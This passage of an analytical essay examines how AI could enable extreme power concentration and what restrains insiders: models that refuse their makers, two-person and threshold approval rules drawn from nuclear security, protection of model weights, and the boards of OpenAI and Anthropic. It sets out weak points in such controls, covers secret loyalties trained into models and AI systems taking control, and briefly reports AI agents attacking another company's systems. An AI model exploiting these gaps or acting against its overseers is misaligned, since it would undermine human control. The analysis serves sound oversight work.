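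Physical force is probably the strongest of these obstacles today, because armies still consist mostly of people. This obstacle will weaken as armies automate, and governments can decide how quickly that happens and whose orders the machines will follow.

### Models that refuse their makers

If AI systems replace people who might have refused an order, companies could train the systems to refuse it too. Anthropic tries to do this. In January 2026, it published a constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to behave. In it, Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands", and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

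A model that reliably did this would be a formidable obstacle wherever the company used it. It couldn't be bribed, worn down or threatened with the loss of its income. Without the model's help, plotters would have to recruit people to do the work.

Cotra proposes that models should obey the law rather than the company, but the people most able to misuse a model can often change it. Companies already keep helpful-only versions, and the research head at Larkfield, acting alone, can alter the training aims. Cotra therefore also proposes internal controls that would make it hard for a chief executive to train models differently in secret. One such control would require several people to approve changes to training, and outside auditors would have to confirm that it worked.

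Even an unaltered model might not detect what it was being used for, because it often has only a single task and what somebody has chosen to tell it. An employee on the same project can hear gossip, notice who has stopped coming to meetings and remember last month's odd request. It may also be hard to determine who has authority. In a disputed election, each side could accuse the other of seizing power, and a model that refused to help either might still affect the result.

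Copies of a model don't act independently as people do. If 200 employees each have a 2% chance of refusing an order, at least one will very probably refuse. If 200 copies of one model see the same order, their answers will tend to agree, because the same training produced them all. The chance that any of them refuses may stay much closer to 2%. This helps the public when the training is good, because nearly every copy will refuse a harmful order, but a flaw in the training would affect every copy at once.

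Some people would object to such training because a model that may defy its makers is harder to correct when its judgement is wrong. A company can reduce this problem by training the model only to refuse to take part, without deceiving anyone or resisting being switched off. But a refusal wouldn't expose a plot to anyone outside, and the plotters could look for another model.

### Estimates of the risk

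On 26 November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nonplus published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay that Forethought's newsletter also carried. It estimates a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that involve the leader of an AI company but no head of government add up to about 8%.

Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The second is a large assumption. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that whether anyone could make AI reliably follow human intentions while it was improving itself without human help is "something we are least certain about". If AI systems didn't obey anyone, a small group couldn't use them to rule, though the systems might take control themselves. Someone who gave the two assumptions together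 a 50% chance of holding would halve the first estimate to 11.5%, then add whatever risk remained if they failed.

The numbers rest mostly on the judgement of one writer, who describes them as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The ranges given are wide, and there are no past cases to check them against. The numbers are more useful for comparing routes than for deciding whether the total is 23% or, say, 10%.

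In that comparison, heads of government play a part in more than half of the risk. The most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI or an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. The writer assigns less risk to company leaders acting without a head of government, mainly because their own government could see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker where companies can hide their best models from officials.

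The 8% also understates how much the conduct of company leaders matters. A president who wanted to use a frontier system to stay in power would need somebody to train it, run it and keep quiet about it. The president would have to persuade only one person if a single executive could agree to that alone, but would have to persuade or replace several if the company's systems required all of them to approve the work.

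## Do two-person rules restrain insiders?

A company can make its model harder to misuse by requiring more people to agree to a dangerous act, and the smallest increase is from one person to two. The American armed forces have guarded nuclear weapons with a two-person rule for decades. Their experience shows fairly clearly which insiders the rule restrains, and it includes one major failure.

### How the rule works for nuclear weapons

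The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, describes the two-person rule as the most important aspect of procedural security. The rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice a mistake or an unauthorised act by the other. U.S. Air Force instructions call places where nobody may work alone "no-lone zones".

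The military doesn't leave either person alone with a bomb, even though both must first pass a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of their personnel file and an interview. Their superiors also reassess them periodically and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

Coded locks add a check by people at another location. *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, quotes an account of allied airfields where a foreign pilot sat in a plane loaded with working American nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered technical controls on the roughly 7,000 weapons assigned to NATO. The resulting locks, called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code.

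A code lock works only if the code stays secret. Anderson cites a claim by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 and misled successive presidents about it. Others say this was only one of the codes involved.

Launching a Minuteman missile takes two officers in an underground control centre. As the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains, they check a coded message, take two keys from a safe and turn them together in switches 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. The missiles then need a second "vote" from another control centre or an aircraft. The crew also needs a launch code from outside, so two officers who tried to launch on their own would lack the code and the second vote.

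A three-person rule may have prevented a nuclear attack in October 1962, when American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. According to Anderson, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. He needed the agreement of two other senior officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Accounts differ on how close Savitsky came to firing. Arkhipov was unusually well placed to refuse, because he was the flotilla's chief of staff and equal in rank to Savitsky.

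### The president's order needs no second vote

All these American controls govern how people carry out an order from the president, but none requires anyone to agree with it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can consult military leaders but doesn't need their approval, and neither they nor Congress can overrule a launch order. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the written policy to 1948, when the National Security Council left the decision to the president.

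Officers must obey orders that are legal and come from the proper authority. They could object that an attack would break the laws of war, but the Congressional Research Service expects such objections to lead to discussion, and perhaps a changed order, more often than to a refusal. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

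The usual defence of this arrangement is speed. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts think the president would have less than ten to decide. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision." But a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first, with no attack under way, could have days to consult people. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would restrict first use for that reason.

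A company's two-person rule could easily have the same gap. If two Larkfield administrators had to approve every copy of the weights, neither could steal them alone. But the rule might not restrain the chief executive, because if the chief executive ordered a copy, the administrators might think their job was to confirm that the order was genuine and then carry it out.

### What a second approver is worth

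Suppose an approver wrongly agrees to 1% of the requests that ought to fail. If two approvers judge independently, both wrongly agree in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of those cases, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the second approver simply follows the first 30% of the time and judges independently the rest of the time. Both then wrongly agree in

0.01 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.00307

of those cases, or about 1 in 326. The second person has made the check about three times as good as a single approver, when the company may believe it is a hundred times as good.

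A third approver with the same habits would reduce the share of bad requests that get through to about 1 in 1,060. But people may relax when they know two others are checking. If the second and third approvers each follow the previous decision 60% of the time, about 1 in 274 bad requests gets through, slightly more than with two approvers.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made this kind of argument about nuclear security. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could increase the risks they were supposed to reduce. Norman (2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* and adds a fourth.

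One reason is common-mode failure. A DC-10 airliner had three sets of hydraulic lines in case one failed, but they ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident there cut them all. Sagan also expected shirking, because people check less carefully when they know others are checking too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, yet it crashed in 2004, apparently because its switches were upside down. The last reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected.

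Norman, who studies how people use technology, adds that the most dedicated workers will get around a safeguard that keeps them from finishing their work. They prop open locked doors and write passwords on notes. He thinks training doesn't stop this, because the people doing it are good, well-motivated staff.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards shouldn't be treated like spare parts, because people affect one another's performance. He thinks the problem arises whenever someone has to decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. That would include approving access to a frontier system.

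### Five missed checks at Minot

On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota collected twelve cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale, a base in Louisiana. The missiles hung on two racks of six, called pylons, and none should have carried a nuclear warhead. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff had decided to replace one of the pylons originally planned for the flight, but the documents that crews used for their daily work still listed the old one, which held six nuclear warheads.

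Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) describes five failures that followed:

- Staff in the storage area didn't examine all the missiles.
- The towing crew began hitching up the pylons before the inspection had finished.
- The crew didn't verify what it was moving, although this took only a flashlight and a look through a small window in each missile. One airman asked a colleague whether the second pylon was "good to go" and accepted the answer.
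- The control centre didn't consult a database that would have identified the pylon as unprepared.
- The plane's navigator looked at one missile, on the pylon that really was harmless.

The bomber flew to Louisiana and stood for about nine hours without a special guard. A crew there then followed the proper procedure and found the warheads.

If five independent checks each miss an error one time in ten, all five will miss it one time in 100,000. Anderson uses Minot to show why this calculation can mislead. Several teams expected harmless missiles because of the outdated documents, so one false belief weakened all their checks. People also relied on colleagues who had relied on somebody else.

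The shortcuts had developed over years. Crews were supposed to finish the first inspection, which should have taken about 45 minutes, before starting other work, but they had begun doing both at once to save time. Bomber units had stopped signing for weapons by serial number at each handover, although missile units still did. A sheet of paper had replaced the placards and orange cones used around harmless pylons. The Defense Science Board found that inspectors had failed to notice these changes, and that some airmen didn't think "verify" meant they had to look.

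Minot was an accident, so we can't use it to estimate how often a two-person rule stops a thief. But a thief could exploit the same failure to check carefully. The Air Force's investigation concluded that the bomber's crew still could not have armed or launched the weapons. That safeguard didn't depend on anyone at Minot paying attention, so the mistaken belief about the missiles couldn't weaken it.

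An AI company could reduce shirking by having the second approver decide before seeing the first one's answer, using information from a different source. It could also insert a few fake requests that should be rejected and count how many are approved. Airports test their screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. In the two-person example, cutting the rate of blind agreement from 30% to 10% would reduce failures from 1 in 326 to about 1 in 917, almost as much improvement as adding a third approver and leaving the rate at 30%.

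### How many approvals to require

Threshold approval extends the two-person rule by letting any *k* of *n* named people approve an act. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, uses such a system to protect a cryptographic key that computers across the internet ultimately rely on to check that an address record is genuine. It uses the key at public ceremonies about four times a year. Each of its two sites has seven outside volunteers who hold the means to unlock the key, and at least three of them must take part. Another seven people hold pieces of a backup, and any five of them can recover the key in an emergency.

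Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently found how to split a secret in this way in 1979. If the secret is 7, for example, three people can each be given one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), which lie on the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person learns nothing about the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Schemes that require more people use curves with more bends. Anderson describes a version that would accept two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals.

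A higher threshold makes misuse less likely but delay more likely. Suppose each of seven people has a 10% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 90% chance of being reachable when needed.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough people are corrupt to misuse the key | Chance that enough people are reachable to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 52% | Over 99.99% |
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 99.98% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 97.4% |
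| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 48% |

Raising the threshold from three to five makes misuse about 146 times less likely, but it leaves the group unable to act about one time in 39. That may be a good trade-off for copying weights, which can usually wait, but a bad one for shutting down a model during an attack. Under a 5-of-7 rule, three corrupt people can also block an action the company badly needs.

These figures again assume that each person is corrupted independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single cause, such as a threat to everyone's job, corrupts all seven people. The 5-of-7 rule would then fail about 1% of the time, more than fifty times as often as the table shows. Requiring all seven signatures wouldn't help, since the same threat would produce all seven. ICANN reduces this danger by choosing keyholders who don't work for it.

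Even ICANN had to change its procedure in April 2020, when the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling. Several of them sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who held the ceremony while others watched online. The staff also signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three, to avoid repeating the exception soon. Banks often require two officers to release a large payment, and Anderson warns that their delegation rules must not let both keys reach one person. At Larkfield, that could happen if the security head took an ordinary week's holiday and lent the research head an approval login.

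### Four acts an AI company could guard

Copying the weights is the easiest act to put under a two-person rule, because it should be rare and both approvers can see where the copy is going. Larkfield could encrypt its stored weights and split the key among several people. But the model has to run on the company's chips all day, and ordinary chips need the weights unencrypted. An administrator might copy them from a working server without touching the encrypted file, so the rule would have to cover the servers too. It should also cover changes to the approval software. Otherwise the security head, who controls everyone's permissions at Larkfield, could create a second approver and impersonate that person.

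The training aims need a different arrangement because a harmful change can look like ordinary work. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues recommend splitting the process among teams. One team might write the rules for the model's conduct, another might write the code that turns those rules into training examples, and a third might run the training. Several people would review all the code. An insider who wanted to give the model a secret loyalty would have to get it past people who understood the neighbouring steps. But two people could still conspire to write and approve the code.

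They also suggest taking a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as training ends. A fingerprint is a short string calculated from the weights, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change it. If several people keep copies of the fingerprint in separate places, they can later check whether anyone has tampered with the model since. But this check can't detect tampering during training, because the fingerprint would be taken from the already corrupted model.

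Davidson and colleagues propose that staff should reach models without safeguards only through a service that records their queries, or only with several people's permission. A company could also make such models only for particular tests and delete them afterwards. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, is harder to control because it can remove safeguards and researchers do it all the time. If Larkfield's staff started 200 such runs a week and a careful review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 50 hours a week. Most would soon become cursory, as they did at Minot. Automatic tests of every new version, with human approval for the suspicious ones, would probably work better.

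Even two people acting together should not be able to alter the logs. The company can send each entry immediately to a second store that someone else controls, so that deleting the original would leave a mismatch. Corrections would appear as new entries beside the old ones. A second copy doesn't prevent misuse, and an act that nobody recorded will be missing from both copies. Davidson and colleagues note that companies may dislike keeping detailed logs because a court could demand them as evidence.

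AI systems could do some of this reviewing, and boredom wouldn't make them careless by the two-hundredth request. But copies of one model share its flaws, so if a model wrote the code, the company would need a different model, or a person, to review it.

### What RAND recommends and what companies report

The best-known advice on this subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and running programmes to detect insider threats. It also recommends building several layers of defence, hiring testers to attack them, and using hardware that keeps weights encrypted while a model is running, which would address the problem of the working server.

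RAND also defined five security levels. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insider threats, level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 should stop most of those hackers' top-priority operations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of internal models, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. The levels mainly measure which attackers a company can keep from stealing a model, so a company could reach a high level and still let its chief executive decide what the model learns.

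When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that access to its model weights required authorisation by two people. But the security standard it was then applying excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, and Anthropic counted staff with standing access to systems that process the weights as sophisticated insiders. A two-person rule would be most useful against those people. OpenAI said in 2024 that it required more than one person's approval for access to stores of research model weights.

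*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports two further measures from Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. The company lets only approved programs run on certain machines, and it limits how fast data can leave its network. If the weights filled two terabytes and data could leave at ten megabytes a second, a thief would need more than two days to get them out. Such a limit complements human approval because it still works when both approvers are careless. Anthropic enforces the limit through its network, whereas RAND's level 4 calls for enforcing it in hardware.

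In its written framework, OpenAI promises extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, even if it never releases the model. The essay calls the details vague or missing and points out that a company might never test some internal models thoroughly enough to learn that they had reached that level.

Rules about weights also leave open other ways to reach the model. In April 2026, on the day Project Glasswing began, unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. They could use the model without copying it, so two-person approval for the weights wouldn't have stopped them.

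These statements come from the companies and don't include how often a second approver has refused. To judge the rule, an outsider would need that number, the results of any fake requests, and a list of people who can bypass the rule in an emergency. Davidson and colleagues add that security should hold against even the most senior executives, a demand few companies have addressed in public. They suggest having a team try to obtain an unguarded model or insert a secret loyalty under realistic conditions. At Larkfield, the team should begin with the chief executive's permissions.

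### When both approvers have the same boss

A two-person rule formally gives each person a veto. But George Tsebelis, the political scientist who developed the theory of veto players, pointed out that a new veto player adds no constraint if they want the same things as an existing one. Two executives who owe their jobs, shares and prospects to the chief executive may privately want different things and still act as though they agreed.

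A leader who can replace approvers can keep trying new ones until both say yes. If each of two approvers has a 50% chance of approving an improper order, both will approve it 25% of the time. If the leader can dismiss those who refuse and try up to three people in each job, the chance of getting two willing approvers rises to (1 − 0.5³)², or about 77%.

President Richard Nixon did something similar in October 1973, when he ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job, and the third in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox the same evening. The two refusals delayed Nixon by a few hours, but they caused such public anger that he soon had to accept a new prosecutor, and Congress began to consider impeachment.

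A subordinate's refusal can still matter if other people hear about it. When Richardson and Ruckelshaus left the Justice Department rather than fire the Watergate special prosecutor, the whole country knew why by the next day. But an AI company's security head might leave under a confidentiality agreement, with an announcement that hides the reason. Rotblat's reasons for leaving Los Alamos were also kept quiet.

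A company can make its approvers more independent without hiring many more of them. At least one could work for another organisation, as ICANN's keyholders do, or serve a fixed term that the chief executive can't cut short. The approval system could also report every refusal and every change of approver to someone above the chief executive. At Larkfield that would have to be the board, where the chief executive has one of the five votes and supplies most of the board's information.

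## Do boards and trusts restrain founders?

A board can usually dismiss the chief executive, which no approval system can do. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later he had the job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving.

### Four votes and 700 signatures

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. Its board had six members, and investors could not vote them out. Four of them voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who chaired the board. The four acted without them, and nobody had the formal power to block the decision.

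The directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). They gave no examples, so staff and investors had to guess what he had done.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the board's decision to remove Altman minutes before the public did. But it supplied the computers OpenAI ran on and had a licence to use its technology. By the following Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier, also signed. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the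 company at $86 billion.

Toner had reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. That might have been true if the work had stopped, but the same people would probably have continued it at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them. Even a director who cared only about the mission therefore had a good reason to give in.

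Some employees who signed may have been bluffing, since signing carries little risk when hundreds of colleagues have already done it. The board had no easy way to find out. It had also made the letter easier to sign by explaining so little. The public had a clear account of the dispute during the Watergate dismissals, but OpenAI's employees had only one vague sentence against a chief executive they knew well.

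Practical power doesn't always favour founders. In 2017 five large investors forced Travis Kalanick out as Uber's chief executive, though he and his allies controlled most of the votes. Adam Neumann also had a majority of the votes at WeWork, an office-rental company, but stepped down as chief executive in 2019 after the company's planned share sale failed. Both companies needed money that investors could withhold. Practical power did favour Sam Altman at OpenAI, which needed its researchers and Microsoft's computers more than its directors.

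That could change if AI systems take over most of the researchers' work, because a walkout would hurt the company much less. A board could then dismiss a chief executive and keep the business running, as long as whoever controlled the servers obeyed the board.

### What the review and the testimony added

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about safety, the pace of development or the company's finances as causes. They found that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct hadn't required it. Altman rejoined the board the day OpenAI published the summary.

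The investigators answered to directors who had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Their conclusions may still be right, but outsiders can't check the reasoning without the report.

Sworn testimony in a lawsuit has since supplied some of the missing detail. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued Altman and the company over its move away from being a charity. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had sent the independent directors before the vote, in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He said much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

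In testimony made public in May 2026, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Murati now runs a competing company, so she isn't a neutral witness. But if she is right, the review separated trust from safety too sharply, because a safety board can't do its job if a chief executive can get a model past it by misreporting what the lawyers said.

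Murati had also signed the letter demanding Altman's return. So she and Sutskever, two of the people with the strongest complaints about him, backed him once the company's survival seemed to depend on his return. A board that relies on executives for evidence can't assume they will support it in a crisis.

### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, objected, and the company changed its plan. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

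According to a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The memorandum uses the word "sole" for the power to appoint but not for the power to remove, so shareholders may also be able to remove directors. The Foundation keeps these rights as long as it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give those shares up.

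On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have to weigh. If a model looked dangerous and a delay would cost $5 billion, the directors could not lawfully consider that cost when deciding whether to delay.

That duty has two weak points. The first is its scope. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security. Releasing a model that can break into computers surely counts, but moving chips from safety research to a new product might not. The second is the Foundation's wealth. It pays for its charitable work out of its 26% stake in the company, which is worth close to $200 billion. A delay that took 10% off the company's value would cost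 the Foundation about $20 billion. A director could sincerely argue that losing so much charitable money harms the mission, which would bring financial considerations back into the decision.

Enforcement falls mainly to the two attorneys general. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general meets regularly with the company and the Foundation. The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. But the right to notice doesn't include a veto, so an attorney general who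 objected would probably have to go to court.

### A committee that has delayed models

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model has passed the company's own risk tests. Under the memorandum, a contract between the Foundation and the company is also to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings and see the same information as its directors.

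Stokel-Walker explains that in everyday practice an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. So the committee has to step in against a decision the chief executive has already made or is about to make.

The committee has done something close to that. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, testified in Musk's case that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other delays followed from the committee's requests for more information, and that nobody had pushed back.

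Kolter's testimony is better evidence than any charter, because it describes a check that people have used. But it leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why, and it doesn't show what would happen in a serious dispute. A company that accepts a two-week delay without complaint might resist a six-month one, particularly if a rival was about to launch. In 2023 nobody doubted the board's authority until the board used it on something that staff and investors cared about.

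The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people for its grant-making. Part-time members with no staff will depend on what OpenAI's employees choose to show them. The campaign could not establish whether the committee had heard about the early warnings before OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems in the summer of 2026.

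The Foundation could fix a lack of committee staff without new powers. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee has no staff of its own, that is most likely because the board hasn't insisted on getting them.

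The overlap between the two boards may help explain that. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, replacing the company's directors would take six votes. The two members who serve only on the Foundation's board would need votes from four of the other nine, who would be voting on colleagues or themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

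Some directors have further ties to the business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the company's first year under the agreement, lists several that emerged from Musk's lawsuit. Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI. He, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI. Two bankers who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are OpenAI customers. Directors who do business with OpenAI have one more reason to avoid a quarrel with its chief executive, though none of this shows that a director has voted badly on safety.

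The states also required OpenAI to appoint, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop one of the main methods for training language models and left the company in 2021. He sits on the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

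The *Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum, made during an uproar over safety. The timing does look convenient, but the choice of person matters more. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 15% within three years. He doesn't think the industry, OpenAI included, is on track to make that risk acceptable. With him on it, the committee is less likely to agree too easily, and he can read the technical evidence himself. He asks people to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify, and the committee could help by publishing its reasons when it delays a model.

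### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. When its shares began trading in November 2026, one special share gave the seven founders 50.1% of general shareholder votes. Another lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders and public shareholders elect the other three. The founders can win almost any ordinary shareholder vote, but they can't use those votes to elect a majority of the board. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, therefore warns against treating the founders' power and the trust's power as percentages of the same vote.

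| Shares | Who holds them | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote each, but never more than 49.9% of general votes together |
| Class F | The seven founders, through one share | 50.1% of general votes, including three board seats |
| Class T | The trust, through one share | Four board seats |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |
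| Class N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

Lichtenberg calculates that each of the seven founders could give away 98% of their shares in the company and still have a say. The special share lapses once the founders' group has included fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

The trust has five seats, and four were filled in October 2026. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They own no shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to overseeing a company, but not to overseeing AI safety.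 None of the four is best known for AI safety research, so they would need good advice to challenge the founders on a technical question.

The trustees choose their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The argument for trusting a few careful people is stronger for the trustees than for the founders, because the trustees don't get richer when a model ships.

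If the board decides by simple majority, the trust's four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei even if the other three all opposed it. But the trust has that majority only if it fills all four seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an early October post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that one had been empty since May 2026. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, two of them Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could usually decide the outcome when the two groups split evenly.

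Anthropic's listing weakened another ordinary safeguard, the independent committee that nominates directors. Because the trust controls most of the board, the stock exchange counts Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need such a committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on its nominating committee. The trust's power over the board, which was meant to restrain the executives, therefore let one of them help choose directors.

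### When employees hold the deciding vote

Another limit on the trust's control comes from Anthropic's employees, who received their own class of shares. These shares have no financial value and carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, so an employee vote may settle a serious dispute over the people the trust chooses.

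Employees are a sensible group to ask in some ways. They understand the technology, and many joined Anthropic because they worried about AI. If the trustees became careless or fell under somebody's influence, outsiders might not notice for years, while the staff would see the effects in their jobs. The founders would also have to explain themselves to hundreds or thousands of people before removing a trustee or director they disliked.

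But OpenAI's employees have shown how such a vote might go. In November 2023 more than 90% of them sided with Sam Altman, the chief executive, against the board. If they had held a formal vote on the directors, Altman would have won easily, without Microsoft's help. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's founders are at least as popular with their staff, and its employees own shares that would probably fall in value during a public fight over leadership. The staff vote protects the trust best against unpopular founders, who would be easier to restrain anyway.

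A secret ballot would help. OpenAI's employees signed a letter their colleagues could read, and some may have signed because everyone else had. Hearing the trustees' full case before voting would also help employees, because the OpenAI board badly hurt itself by staying silent.

The founders can also put pressure on the board without a vote, by threatening to leave together. They have left a company together before, and they now run much of Anthropic's research, computing and policy work. If the trust won a board vote to dismiss Amodei and the other six founders left with him, Anthropic might lose most of the people who know how the company works.

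### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

The trust has only limited power to stop company decisions, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss reprint from the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that it can do so. The filing denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes, so trustees don't vote on whether a model goes on sale. The company needs their approval for a risk report that relies heavily on the danger from rivals' systems, and must notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Otherwise, trustees can advise, or choose different directors and wait for them to act.

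At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment for an ordinary release is good enough. The board, whose safety and risk committee had two members in October, could presumably overrule them. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on a dangerous model. OpenAI's committee has a written power to halt a release, which Anthropic's trust lacks. The trust's members are more independent, though, since nine of the eleven people with the power to replace OpenAI's directors are those directors themselves.

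Each company could improve its design by copying part of the other's. OpenAI could appoint more directors who serve only on the Foundation's board, and Anthropic could give its safety committee a written right to halt a release.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

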